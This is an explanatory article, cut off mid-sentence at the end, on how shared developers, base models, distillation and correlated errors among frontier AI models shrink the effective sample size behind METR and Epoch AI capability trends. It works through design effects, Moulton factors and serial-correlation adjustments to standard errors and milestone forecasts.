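# Dependence among frontier AI models and the effective sample size of capability trends

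## What counts as a data point in an AI capability trend?

An AI capability trend is a line through the test scores of successive AI models, plotted by release date. Its slope is used to measure how fast AI is improving, and forecasters extend the line to estimate when AI systems will reach a given level of ability. The most cited trends are based on one or two dozen models. With so few, it matters a lot which models are included and whether each one adds information or mostly duplicates information from neighbouring models.

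Each model needs a single score. A score on one benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) soon stops being useful, because models go from failing nearly all of the benchmark to passing nearly all of it within a few years, sometimes within months. After that, it cannot separate a strong model from a stronger one. Forecasters therefore favour two measures that stay useful for longer, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

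### Two ways of giving a model one score

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks that take a person between one second and 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and ran each model about eight times on each one. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time, and took the point where the curve crosses 50% as the model's horizon. The horizon was two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025).

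On a logarithmic scale, every doubling is the same vertical step, so steady exponential growth makes a straight line. The researchers therefore fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. Using 12 frontier models (the paper's discussion section has 11), they found a doubling time of 207 days. They didn't try a more complex curve because the line already fitted very closely and, with so few models, they judged that extra parameters would be more likely to overfit than to forecast well.

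In January 2026 METR released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks and new estimates for 14 models, 11 of which set records at release. Such a revision can change existing data points. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. Each horizon is also a noisy estimate. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with an interval from 5 hours to 66.

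Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, merges many benchmarks into one scale, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method borrows from school testing, where pupils who sat different exams still need comparable marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first applied it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the model's expected score on the benchmark is

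$$\sigma(\alpha(C - D)),$$

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The fit finds all these values at once. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that Epoch then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that it leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark results between 10% and 90%. The fit doesn't use release dates or developers, so a steady rise over the years comes from the benchmark results themselves. Because everything is fitted together, one model's score can shift with the results of other models, which Kwa and colleagues listed among the complications they wanted to avoid.

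### Only the record-setters

Most releases are left out of frontier trends, which usually include a model only if it scored higher at release than every earlier one. Two releases in early 2023 show why. On 24 February Meta released four sizes of its LLaMA model, which score between 96 and 110 on the ECI, and eighteen days later OpenAI released GPT-4, which scores 126. A line through all five would describe the mix of available models more than the best that AI could do.

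Epoch AI applied the rule to well over a hundred releases, using data as of 1 September 2026. It fitted a separate line from September 2024 on, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Thirteen models count toward that line. OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview on the same day, but only o1-mini, which scored higher, is in the fit. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is also excluded, although its score of 161.6 is within a point of the record that Claude Fable 5 had set in June.

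METR made similar choices. For Time Horizon 1.1, it did not re-test several models because they were far from the frontier when released and were unlikely to change the trend. It kept the old measurements for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because re-testing them would have required large changes to the testing software. Its trend line back to 2019 therefore combines measurements from two different sets of tasks.

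Trends based only on public releases also leave out models that developers have not released. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. An earlier Anthropic document had put the figure at 1.7, and METR attributed the difference to its inclusion of new, unreleased models. The difference is small relative to the 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but it came from a choice about which models to include.

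### The line and its standard error

Write t for a model's release date and y for its score (or, for time horizons, the logarithm of its score). The trend is then

$$y = a + bt + e.$$

Here a is the height of the line at date zero, b is its slope, and e is the part of the model's score that the line does not account for. Least squares estimates a and b, which cannot be observed directly, by choosing the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. Each model's residual is its vertical gap from the fitted line.

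As a convenient example, the table below gives Epoch AI's scores and dates for thirteen reasoning models. The last two columns are calculated from the least-squares line.

| Model | Developer | Release | ECI | Line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.64 | 137.30 | −0.66 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 141.02 | +1.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.63 | 145.06 | −0.43 |
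| o3 | OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.06 | 145.68 | +1.38 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.51 | 147.82 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | 150.07 | −0.07 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 152.44 | −2.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 154.07 | −1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 154.96 | +0.11 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 157.14 | −0.92 |
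| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.55 | 158.23 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | 160.13 | +1.58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.48 | 161.95 | +0.53 |

The slope is 14.2 points a year. Had one training run gone a little better, or another a little worse, the points would sit elsewhere and the line would tilt differently. The standard error of the slope is the typical size of that tilt, and the textbook formula for it is

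$$SE(b) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum (t - \bar{t})^2}}.$$

The numerator s is the typical size of a residual, calculated by adding up the squared residuals, dividing by the number of models minus two, and taking the square root. The denominator measures how widely the release dates spread around their average. The slope is more certain when the models scatter less around the trend line, when their release dates span a longer period, or when there are more models.

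For the thirteen models, s is 1.16 points and the denominator is 1.84 years, which gives a standard error of 0.63 points a year. With thirteen models, a 95% interval extends about 2.2 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from 12.8 to 15.6 points a year. Ho and colleagues use the same kind of calculation for their intervals on algorithmic progress (the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given capability).

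### From a slope to a date

A milestone date is the date at which the line reaches a chosen height. For a level Y, set a + bt equal to Y and solve:

$$t = \frac{Y - a}{b}.$$

Epoch AI's line reaches a score of 166 around 21 September 2026. The band Epoch draws around the line is a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model, and it allows for both error in the line and the scatter of models around it. The band's upper edge reaches 166 in late May 2026 and its lower edge in late December, so an uncertainty of a few points in the score corresponds to seven months in the date.

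Kwa and colleagues calculate when AI would reach a time horizon of one month, which they take as 167 working hours. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of that. At 218 days per doubling, AI would reach the one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were only half as long, reaching it would take one more doubling, a delay of 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, the delay would be 4.8 years.

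Each day of error in the doubling time therefore shifts the date by eight days. Kwa and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, so eight doublings would take between 3.6 and 5.3 years. The choice of starting year can matter more. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 has a doubling time of 196.5 days for the series since 2019 and 88.6 days for the models since 2024, so eight doublings would take 4.3 years at the slower rate and 1.9 years at the faster.

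### Ten copies of one model

The textbook standard error is right only if the models' e's are uncorrelated with one another. The slope is a weighted sum of the thirteen scores, so its error is a weighted sum of the thirteen e's. The variance of that error (its expected square) has one term for each model and one for each of the 78 pairs of models. The textbook formula leaves out the pair terms, which are zero when the e's are uncorrelated.

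Suppose a developer releases the same model ten times under ten names. The chart gains ten points, all at the same height. Counting them separately would overstate the evidence, because if the model happened to be unusually strong for its date, all ten points repeat the same piece of luck. They therefore have an effective sample size of one, where effective sample size means the number of independent observations that would give the same precision as the related ones at hand.

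The standard error formula does not correct for this. If each of Epoch's thirteen models is entered ten times, the fitted line does not change, but the standard error falls from 0.63 points a year to 0.18 because the formula uses 130 points instead of 13. The confidence interval becomes less than a third as wide, even though the copies add no information about AI progress.

Analysts often replace the formula with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times. Each resample consists of thirteen random draws from the thirteen models, with each model put back after it is drawn, so some models appear two or three times and, on average, about a third do not appear at all. The analyst fits a line to each of several thousand resamples and records its slope. The middle 95% of these slopes is the interval. The bootstrap needs no formula for the standard error and copes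 well with oddly shaped scatter, but drawing models one at a time still treats each as a separate piece of evidence. If the data listed each model ten times, for 130 entries, the bootstrap interval would shrink much as the formula's did. Analysts can also choose to resample something other than models. METR's headline intervals come from resampling tasks and test runs, with the set of models fixed.

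Real models fall between exact copies and independent observations. OpenAI made ten of the thirteen models in Epoch's fit. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro came out two months apart and scored 150.00 and 150.29, but the calculation above counts them as two observations, just as it does GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

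## In what ways are frontier models related to one another?

Some frontier models are clearly related by name, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. Less visible ties can arise when a developer builds a model on an older one, trains it on a rival's outputs, or uses a method that the whole industry adopted within a few months. Any of these ties can make two models deviate from the trend line in the same direction.

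### How models come to be related

Models from one developer usually have the most in common. Many of the same people train them, on much the same data, with the same code and computing clusters. When a company opens a large new data centre, its next few models all benefit, and a mistake in filtering training data may weaken several releases before anyone notices. Developers also carry testing habits from one model to the next. For 14 of the benchmarks behind the ECI, including the multiple-choice test MMLU, Epoch AI uses scores that developers report themselves, so a company that tests under generous conditions could raise the scores of all its models.

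Some models also share a base model, the network produced by pretraining. In this long and expensive first stage, the network learns to predict text. A developer can then turn one base model into several products with cheaper further training, so if a pretraining run goes unusually well, every product built on it starts from a higher level. Models from different companies can also be related in this way when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network). For example, Hermes 2 Theta, from Nous Research, is a further-trained version of Meta's Llama 3 70B.

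Developers often release several variants on the same day, such as a smaller "mini" or an enhanced "Pro". Anything that made the release early, late, strong or weak is likely to affect all of them. Their scores can still differ a lot. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, score 150.0, 145.8 and 140.9 on the ECI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are much more closely related, because they are the same model with different safeguards. Epoch AI merges test results only when both the name and the release day match, so it counts GPT-5.5 at low and high effort as one model but GPT-5.5 Pro as a separate one.

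In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), and the student can pick up the teacher's mistakes along with its knowledge. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama that it had trained on outputs of its own model R1. Grouping models by developer would link these versions to R1 but not to Qwen or Llama. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained strong models on the answers of weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. The strong model gained most on tasks where the two had differed most beforehand, as one would expect if it was acquiring knowledge that only the weaker model had.

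Methods also spread between companies. Within six months of OpenAI's first reasoning models, three rivals had released their own: Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in December 2024, DeepSeek with R1 in January 2025 and Anthropic with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the ECI record rose from 130.0 to 136.6, and three months later o1 raised it to 142.7. These are the two largest increases since GPT-4. Such a method improves the models of every developer that adopts it, so it can create dependence between companies that share no data, staff or weights.

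### What developers disclose

The lineage of open-weight models is often documented. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, runs a leaderboard that lists each model's size and base architecture, and a name like DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B identifies both the teacher (DeepSeek-R1) and the base model (Llama-70B).

Much less is public about the closed models that set most of the records. Epoch AI publishes a table of models with short descriptions, some of which state a relationship to another model (o3-pro is an enhanced version of o3), but the table has no column for the base model. It estimates training compute for only three of the 23 record-setting models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro, and marks two of those estimates as speculative. It is also hard to tell from a model's name which base model it uses. GPT-5.2, for example, may have the same base model as GPT-5 or a new one.

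Shared errors can suggest that two models are related even when no developer has said so. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, each missed about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,000, and chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. Agreement that close is hard to explain unless one model derives from the other or both derive from a third, but this is an inference.

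Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri made this kind of inference systematic in *PhyloLM* (2024). They borrowed a distance measure from population genetics, used it to compare how 111 open and 45 closed models continue the same texts, and drew family trees from the distances. The trees largely matched the publicly known relationships.

### The record-setters since GPT-4

Epoch AI's July 2026 table can be used to count the visible ties between models. The list below has the record-setters from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro. When two models released on the same day both beat the earlier record, it includes both. Its scores come from an earlier edition of the index than those in the previous section's table, so they differ slightly. The date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is six days earlier than in that table because Google first released an experimental version.

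| Release | Record-setting models (ECI) | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 (125.8) | OpenAI |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (126.9) | Anthropic |
| 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (127.6) | OpenAI |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o (128.8) | OpenAI |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | Anthropic |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini (136.6), o1-preview (135.9) | OpenAI |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 (142.7) | OpenAI |
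| 25 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.9) | Google DeepMind |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 (147.1), o4-mini (146.5) | OpenAI |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro (148.0) | OpenAI |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 (150.0) | OpenAI |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro (150.5) | OpenAI |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.4) | Google DeepMind |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (154.7), GPT-5.2 (153.8) | OpenAI |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (155.9), Claude Opus 4.6 (155.6) | OpenAI, Anthropic |
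| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.9), GPT-5.4 (156.2) | OpenAI |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.3), GPT-5.5 (158.6) | OpenAI |

The 23 models have 17 release dates and come from three developers. OpenAI made 18 of the models, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two. Six dates have two record-setters, and on five of those dates both came from OpenAI. Of the 253 possible pairs of models, 157 (62%) share a developer. If models from the same developer have correlated residuals, then most of the pair terms that the textbook formula leaves out are not zero.

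Keeping only the higher scorer on each date leaves 17 models, 13 of them from OpenAI. (In its text, Epoch AI counts 17 leaders after GPT-4, one more than the table gives.) This removes the most obvious duplicates, but it also drops Claude Opus 4.6, which came from a different company than the model that outscored it.

Similar scores are weak evidence that two models are related. Among models released on the same day, the closest pair is GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from rival companies and score 0.3 points apart, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro score 2.7 points apart. A model that sets a record usually beats the previous record by only a little, so unrelated models released around the same time tend to have similar scores.

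The list of record-setters also changes with the edition of the index. Claude Fable 5, one of the few from outside OpenAI, enters or leaves the list on a difference of less than a point. In the July edition it scores 161.0 and just misses the record. It had led GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160 in an edition reported earlier by ProPakistani, a news site, and it leads again in Epoch's September data.

The three models before 2023 in METR's trend are GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, all from OpenAI. Points at the ends of a line have the most influence on its slope, so the doubling time since 2019 depends heavily on one developer's progress.

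### Do related models make the same mistakes?

The most direct evidence of similarity comes from wrong answers, since two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often the two chose the same wrong option.

One study measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using two public leaderboards with questions from MMLU. Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and HELM, run by Stanford, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. Two models picking at random among the wrong options would agree 12.7% of the time on Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, and 33% of the time on HELM, where they have four. On average, pairs of models agreed 42.3% of the time on Hugging Face and 60%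 on HELM. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than they would by chance.

The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations themselves for comparison. The models tended to be too generous or too harsh on the same résumés. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

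In a regression on pairs of models, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate on Hugging Face, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, and the researchers could not test architecture because many of the models are proprietary. When both HELM models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed 13.5 points more often, about six times the effect of sharing a company.

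Strong models resemble one another even across companies. Common training data and methods may be part of the reason. Another explanation is that a strong model mostly misses questions with a very tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key, and two strong models may well choose the same option on those questions even without shared data or methods.

Goel and colleagues found the same rise with capability using a different measure, which they call CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). An older measure, error consistency, counts two different wrong answers as agreement. CAPA counts them as disagreement, and it uses the probability that each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice. It is

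$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}.$$

Here c_obs is how often the two models would agree if each drew its answers from its own probabilities, and c_exp is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Suppose two models each give the right option a probability of 80% on average, on questions with ten options. If they were independent, they would agree about 64% of the time, nearly always because both were right. If they agree 75% of the time instead, CAPA is 0.30, or 30% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Goel and colleagues report that CAPA rises among popular frontier models as they become more capable.

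Both studies date from the first half of 2025, and their evidence on shared mistakes comes largely from multiple-choice questions. Eleven of the 23 record-setting models came out later. Models can fail METR's longer tasks in many more ways, so agreement on those tasks could be higher or lower.

### Shared mistakes and shared residuals

Models that make the same mistakes do not necessarily deviate from the trend together. Suppose two models miss the same 20% of a benchmark, and both score exactly what the trend line predicts for their release dates. Their residuals are zero even though they share every mistake. Now suppose one company trains two models with an unusually large amount of compute, and both score three points above the line but miss completely different questions. Only the second kind of dependence makes the textbook standard error of the slope wrong.

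The two kinds of similarity also need different data. With 14,042 questions, a researcher can measure quite precisely how similar two models' mistakes are. But each model has only one residual per trend, so a single pair of models provides almost no information about how residuals correlate. Estimating that correlation requires pooling many pairs of the same kind, but the record-setters since GPT-4 come from only three developers.

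Shared mistakes can produce shared residuals. A benchmark is a sample of the tasks its makers could have chosen, and if it happens to include many that one group of models fails, the whole group scores too low. METR has measured the extent to which models succeed on the same tasks. The effect on the trend line's slope depends on which models the error affects. Lowering every score by one point leaves the slope unchanged, while lowering only the later models' scores makes the line flatter.

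Grading by AI can have a similar effect. When Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B grade written answers, it marked 71% of those from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). Across nine graders, models more similar to the grader got higher marks even after controlling for accuracy. On a benchmark graded this way, relatives of the grader would all score too high.

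Ho and colleagues provide evidence more directly relevant to trends by comparing models' scores on single benchmarks with the scores that their overall capability predicted. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse on the coding test. The researchers call this weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things. Such strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out in an index built from many benchmarks. They are less likely to cancel out in METR's trend, which is based largely on software tasks, so models from a company that concentrates on code could score above the trend line for several releases in a row.

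OpenAI's residuals in the previous section's table show no such pattern. Five of its ten models are above the line and five below, and their average residual is only 0.1 points. But this is a weak test, because most of the points are OpenAI's and the line has to pass through the middle of them. If every OpenAI model had been two points better, the line would have risen by most of that amount and the residuals would have changed little.

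There is a clearer sign that models from different companies deviate from the trend together. All four models that set records from February to June 2024 scored three to four points below a single straight line fitted to the top scores on each of the 17 dates. Two came from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, and all four preceded the first reasoning models, so grouping models by developer would not capture what they have in common.

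## How much information do dependent models carry?

Models that miss the trend line together, like the four record-setters of early 2024, carry less information than the same number of unrelated models. How much less depends on how strongly their deviations are correlated and on what an analyst wants to estimate. If the deviations of any two models from the same developer had a correlation of 0.5, Epoch AI's thirteen reasoning models would count as about three independent models for estimating their average level, but about twenty for estimating how fast scores rise.

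### The average level

Suppose each model's deviation from the true trend, e, has variance σ². If these deviations are independent, the average of n of them has variance σ²/n.

Now suppose that the models come in clusters of m, that any two e's in the same cluster have correlation r (the intraclass correlation), and that different clusters are unrelated. The variance of the sum of all n e's has a term σ² for each model. It also has a term rσ² for each pairing of a model with one of its m − 1 cluster-mates. The total is nσ²[1 + (m − 1)r], and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

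$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1 + (m-1)r].$$

The factor in brackets is the variance inflation, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish named the design effect. It arises in surveys because interviewers often question several people in the same village to save on travel, and neighbours tend to give similar answers. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For 20 models in clusters of four with r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 20 models count as 8 independent models.

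More models from the same developers add little to the effective sample size. With five developers and r = 0.5, it cannot exceed 10, however many models each releases. Four more models from these developers would raise it from 8 to 8.2 at most, while four from a sixth developer would raise it to 9.6.

When clusters differ in size, m − 1 becomes Var(m)/m̄ + m̄ − 1, where m̄ is the average cluster size and Var(m) is the variance of the sizes. The variance term makes a large difference for the 23 record-setters since GPT-4, whose three developers form clusters of 18, three and two models. With r = 0.2, using only the average cluster size of 7.7 would give an effective sample size of 9.9. The full formula gives 6.2, because most of the models are in one cluster.

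### The slope

For a slope, the release dates matter too. Least squares gives each model a weight proportional to the distance between its release date and the average date:

$$w_i = \frac{t_i - \bar{t}}{\sum (t - \bar{t})^2}.$$

Models released before the average date have negative weights, so a lucky early model flattens the line, while a lucky late model steepens it. When two models share the same luck, their effects on the slope add up if they were released on the same day and cancel if one came out well before the average date and the other well after.

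The economist Brent Moulton put this into a formula for the variance inflation of a slope:

$$1 + \left[\frac{\mathrm{Var}(m)}{\bar{m}} + \bar{m} - 1\right] r_x r_e.$$

Here r_e is the intraclass correlation of the e's, and r_x is the intraclass correlation of the release dates. For every pair of models in the same cluster, we multiply the two models' deviations from the average release date. r_x is the average of these products divided by the average squared deviation. It is 1 if all the models in each cluster came out on the same day, and close to 0 if release dates are unrelated to cluster membership.

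When r_x is 1, even a weak correlation between e's can greatly increase the standard error. *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015) describes Moulton's best-known example, which relates the earnings of 18,946 Americans to characteristics of their states. The e's of two workers from the same state had a correlation of only 0.032. But the average state had 387 workers, all with the same value of the state characteristic, so the variance inflation was 1 + 386 × 0.032, or about 13.3. The true standard error was therefore 3.7 times the textbook one.

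AI releases come in much smaller clusters, and r_x can differ a lot between them. The table below shows three ways to group 20 models into five clusters of four, all with r_e = 0.5. The last two columns give the effective sample sizes.

| Grouping | r_x | Average level | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five release days, with four models on each | 1.00 | 8 | 8 |
| Five developers, each active in a different fifth of the period | 0.95 | 8 | 8.2 |
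| Five developers, each releasing one model in each of four yearly rounds | −0.33 | 8 | 40 |

The full penalty for dependence applies to models released on the same day. In the bottom row, by contrast, each developer has two models before the average date and two after, and the models' weights in the slope estimate sum to zero. If a developer is always three points above the trend, its early models flatten the line as much as its late ones steepen it. The developer's constant advantage accounts for half of each model's variance, and that half cancels out of the slope.

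The 20 models then count as 40 because independent models with the same total variance would have no shared error to cancel. Medical researchers gain in the same way when they measure a patient before and after treatment, because whatever is constant about the patient drops out of the difference. In general, if every developer's models are centred on the average date, r_x is −1/(m − 1), which is close to zero for a large cluster, and the variance inflation is 1 − r_e.

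### When a developer's advantage does not cancel

A constant advantage for one developer's models leaves the slope unchanged only if their average release date matches that of all the models in the fit. Ten of the thirteen models in Epoch's fit are OpenAI's, and they came out, on average, only 19 days before the average date of all thirteen. If all ten had scored two points higher, the average level would have risen by 1.5 points and the slope would have fallen by 0.3 points a year. Anthropic's only model in the fit, Claude Fable 5, is the latest of the thirteen. If it alone had scored two points higher, the slope would have risen by 0.45 points a year.

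A developer that enters late or stops setting records early therefore strongly influences the slope. The middle row of the table shows the extreme case, in which developers succeed one another and nearly the full penalty applies.

A developer's advantage also affects the estimated slope if it grows over time. Suppose a developer releases one model a year before the average date and another a year after. A constant two-point advantage raises both scores equally, and its effects on the slope cancel because the two models have opposite weights. If the developer instead improves two points a year faster than the industry, its first model is two points below the trend and its second is two points above. The first model's shortfall steepens the slope because its weight is negative, and the second model's higher score steepens it further.

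Moulton's formula does not account for this effect because it assumes that every pair of models in a cluster has the same correlation. Montes-Rojas (2016), in *An equicorrelation Moulton factor in the presence of arbitrary intra-cluster correlation*, warns about standard errors that rely on this assumption when it is false. Cameron and Miller (2025) explain in *Spatially Correlated Data* that least squares depends on the correlation within a cluster between the products of date and e. For a developer that improves faster than average, those products are positive at both ends of the period.

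Differences between developers' rates of progress also limit how much precision additional models can add. Suppose developers' long-run rates vary with a standard deviation of 3 points a year, and an analyst has data from five developers that were all active throughout the period. The slope then estimates the rate for developers in general with a standard error of at least 3/√5, or 1.3 points a year, no matter how many models from those five are included. The textbook formula gives 0.63 points a year for Epoch's thirteen models.

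### Correlation that fades with time

Some dependence between models has no clear boundary. A new training method may improve all the models released within a few months of each other, then matter less as later methods replace it. The simplest description assumes that models come out at equal intervals and that two models k releases apart have correlation rᵏ.

In a long series, a typical model has one other model on each side at every distance, so its correlations with all the others add up to

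$$2(r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots) = \frac{2r}{1-r}.$$

Adding 1 for the model's own variance gives a variance inflation of (1 + r)/(1 − r), and the effective sample size is

$$n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}.$$

Twelve models with r = 0.5 count as 12 × 0.5/1.5 = 4.

This is an approximation for large samples, because models near the ends of the series have close neighbours on only one side. Zwiers and von Storch (1993), in *Taking Serial Correlation into Account in Tests of the Mean*, give the exact version for an average:

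$$\frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right) r^k}.$$

This formula gives the twelve models an effective sample size of 4.5. For a slope, the general formula in the next part gives 5.8. The reduction is smaller for a slope because neighbouring models have different weights, and the two on either side of the average date have weights of opposite sign.

Climate researchers also use the simple approximation for trends. Santer, Wigley and colleagues (2000), in *Statistical significance of trends and trend differences in layer-average atmospheric temperature*, applied it to 60 seasonal temperatures from 1979 to 1993. Correlations between neighbouring seasons ranged from 0.60 to 0.86, depending on the dataset and the layer of the atmosphere, so the 60 values carried as much information as 5 to 15 independent ones.

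They then used the effective sample size in place of n twice, to calculate s and to choose how many standard errors the interval should extend. With twelve models and r = 0.5, these two changes would make the interval more than four times as wide. The sum of squared residuals would be divided by 2 instead of 10, which multiplies the standard error by 2.2, and the interval would extend 4.3 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 2.2.

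That looks too harsh for a slope that carries as much information as 5.8 independent models. But analysts rarely know r and have to estimate it from the residuals. The estimate is usually too low, and the problem is worse in small samples (Kirchner, 1996, *Data Analysis Toolkit #11*). In simulations with trended data, Park and Mitchell (1979, *Estimating the autocorrelated error model with trended data*) found that every practical method they tried seriously underestimated the standard errors. Santer and colleagues report that even the strict version of the adjustment finds significant trends somewhat too often in simulations.

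AI models don't come out at equal intervals. The gaps between Epoch's thirteen models range from 16 days to 104. It therefore makes more sense to let the correlation depend on the number of days between two releases:

$$\rho_{ij} = r^{|t_i - t_j|/g},$$

where r is the correlation between models released g days apart. Suppose it is 0.5 at 90 days. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, released 16 days apart, then have a correlation of 0.88. For GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, 61 days apart, it is 0.63, and for the first and last of the thirteen models it is below 0.01.

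Under this assumption, the thirteen models carry as much information about their average level as 3.0 independent models. Adding a new model every day over the same 21 months would raise that only to 3.1, since each would mostly duplicate the information from models released around the same time. Observing the trend for longer would add far more information.

The formula gives two models released on the same day a correlation of 1. That is too high for pairs like GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which scored nine points apart. An analyst can allow for variation specific to each model by multiplying all the correlations between different models by a constant below 1.

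### Any pattern of correlation

Most models have several ties at once. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, share a developer and a release day, and both came out a month after GPT-5.3 Codex. All the formulas for the average and the slope are special cases of one rule, which holds for any weighted sum of the e's:

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\sum_i w_i e_i\right) = \sigma^2 \sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j \rho_{ij}.$$

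The correlation of a model with itself, ρ_ii, is 1. For the average, every weight is 1/n. For the slope, the weights are those given earlier. Cameron and Miller's 2015 guide gives the rule in matrix form, which covers the line's height and slope together:

$$(X'X)^{-1}\,X'\Omega X\,(X'X)^{-1}.$$

X has one row per model, containing a 1 and the release date, and Ω holds the variances and covariances of all the e's.

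The height of the line on a future date is also a weighted sum, so the rule applies to forecasts too. The next table applies the rule to the release dates of Epoch's thirteen models, using correlations assumed for illustration. The forecast is for June 2027, a year after the last of these models was released.

| Assumed correlation | Average level | Slope | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 13 | 13 |
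| 0.5 between models from the same developer | 2.9 | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| 0.5 at 90 days, fading with the gap | 3.0 | 5.4 | 4.6 |

The two assumptions have nearly the same effect on the average level, but their effects on the slope differ almost fourfold. A forecast a year ahead depends mostly on the slope, so its effective sample size is closer to the slope's. Zwiers and von Storch point out that an effective sample size has no unique definition, because what counts as information depends on the quantity being estimated. Saying that thirteen AI models are "really" three is therefore incomplete without specifying that quantity.

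These figures also don't show directly how wrong a textbook standard error would be. They assume that the analyst knows σ², but the textbook formula estimates it from the residuals. When the e's are correlated, the fitted line tends to follow them and leaves residuals that are too small. If V_level and V_slope are the variance inflations for the average and the slope, the expected value of s² is

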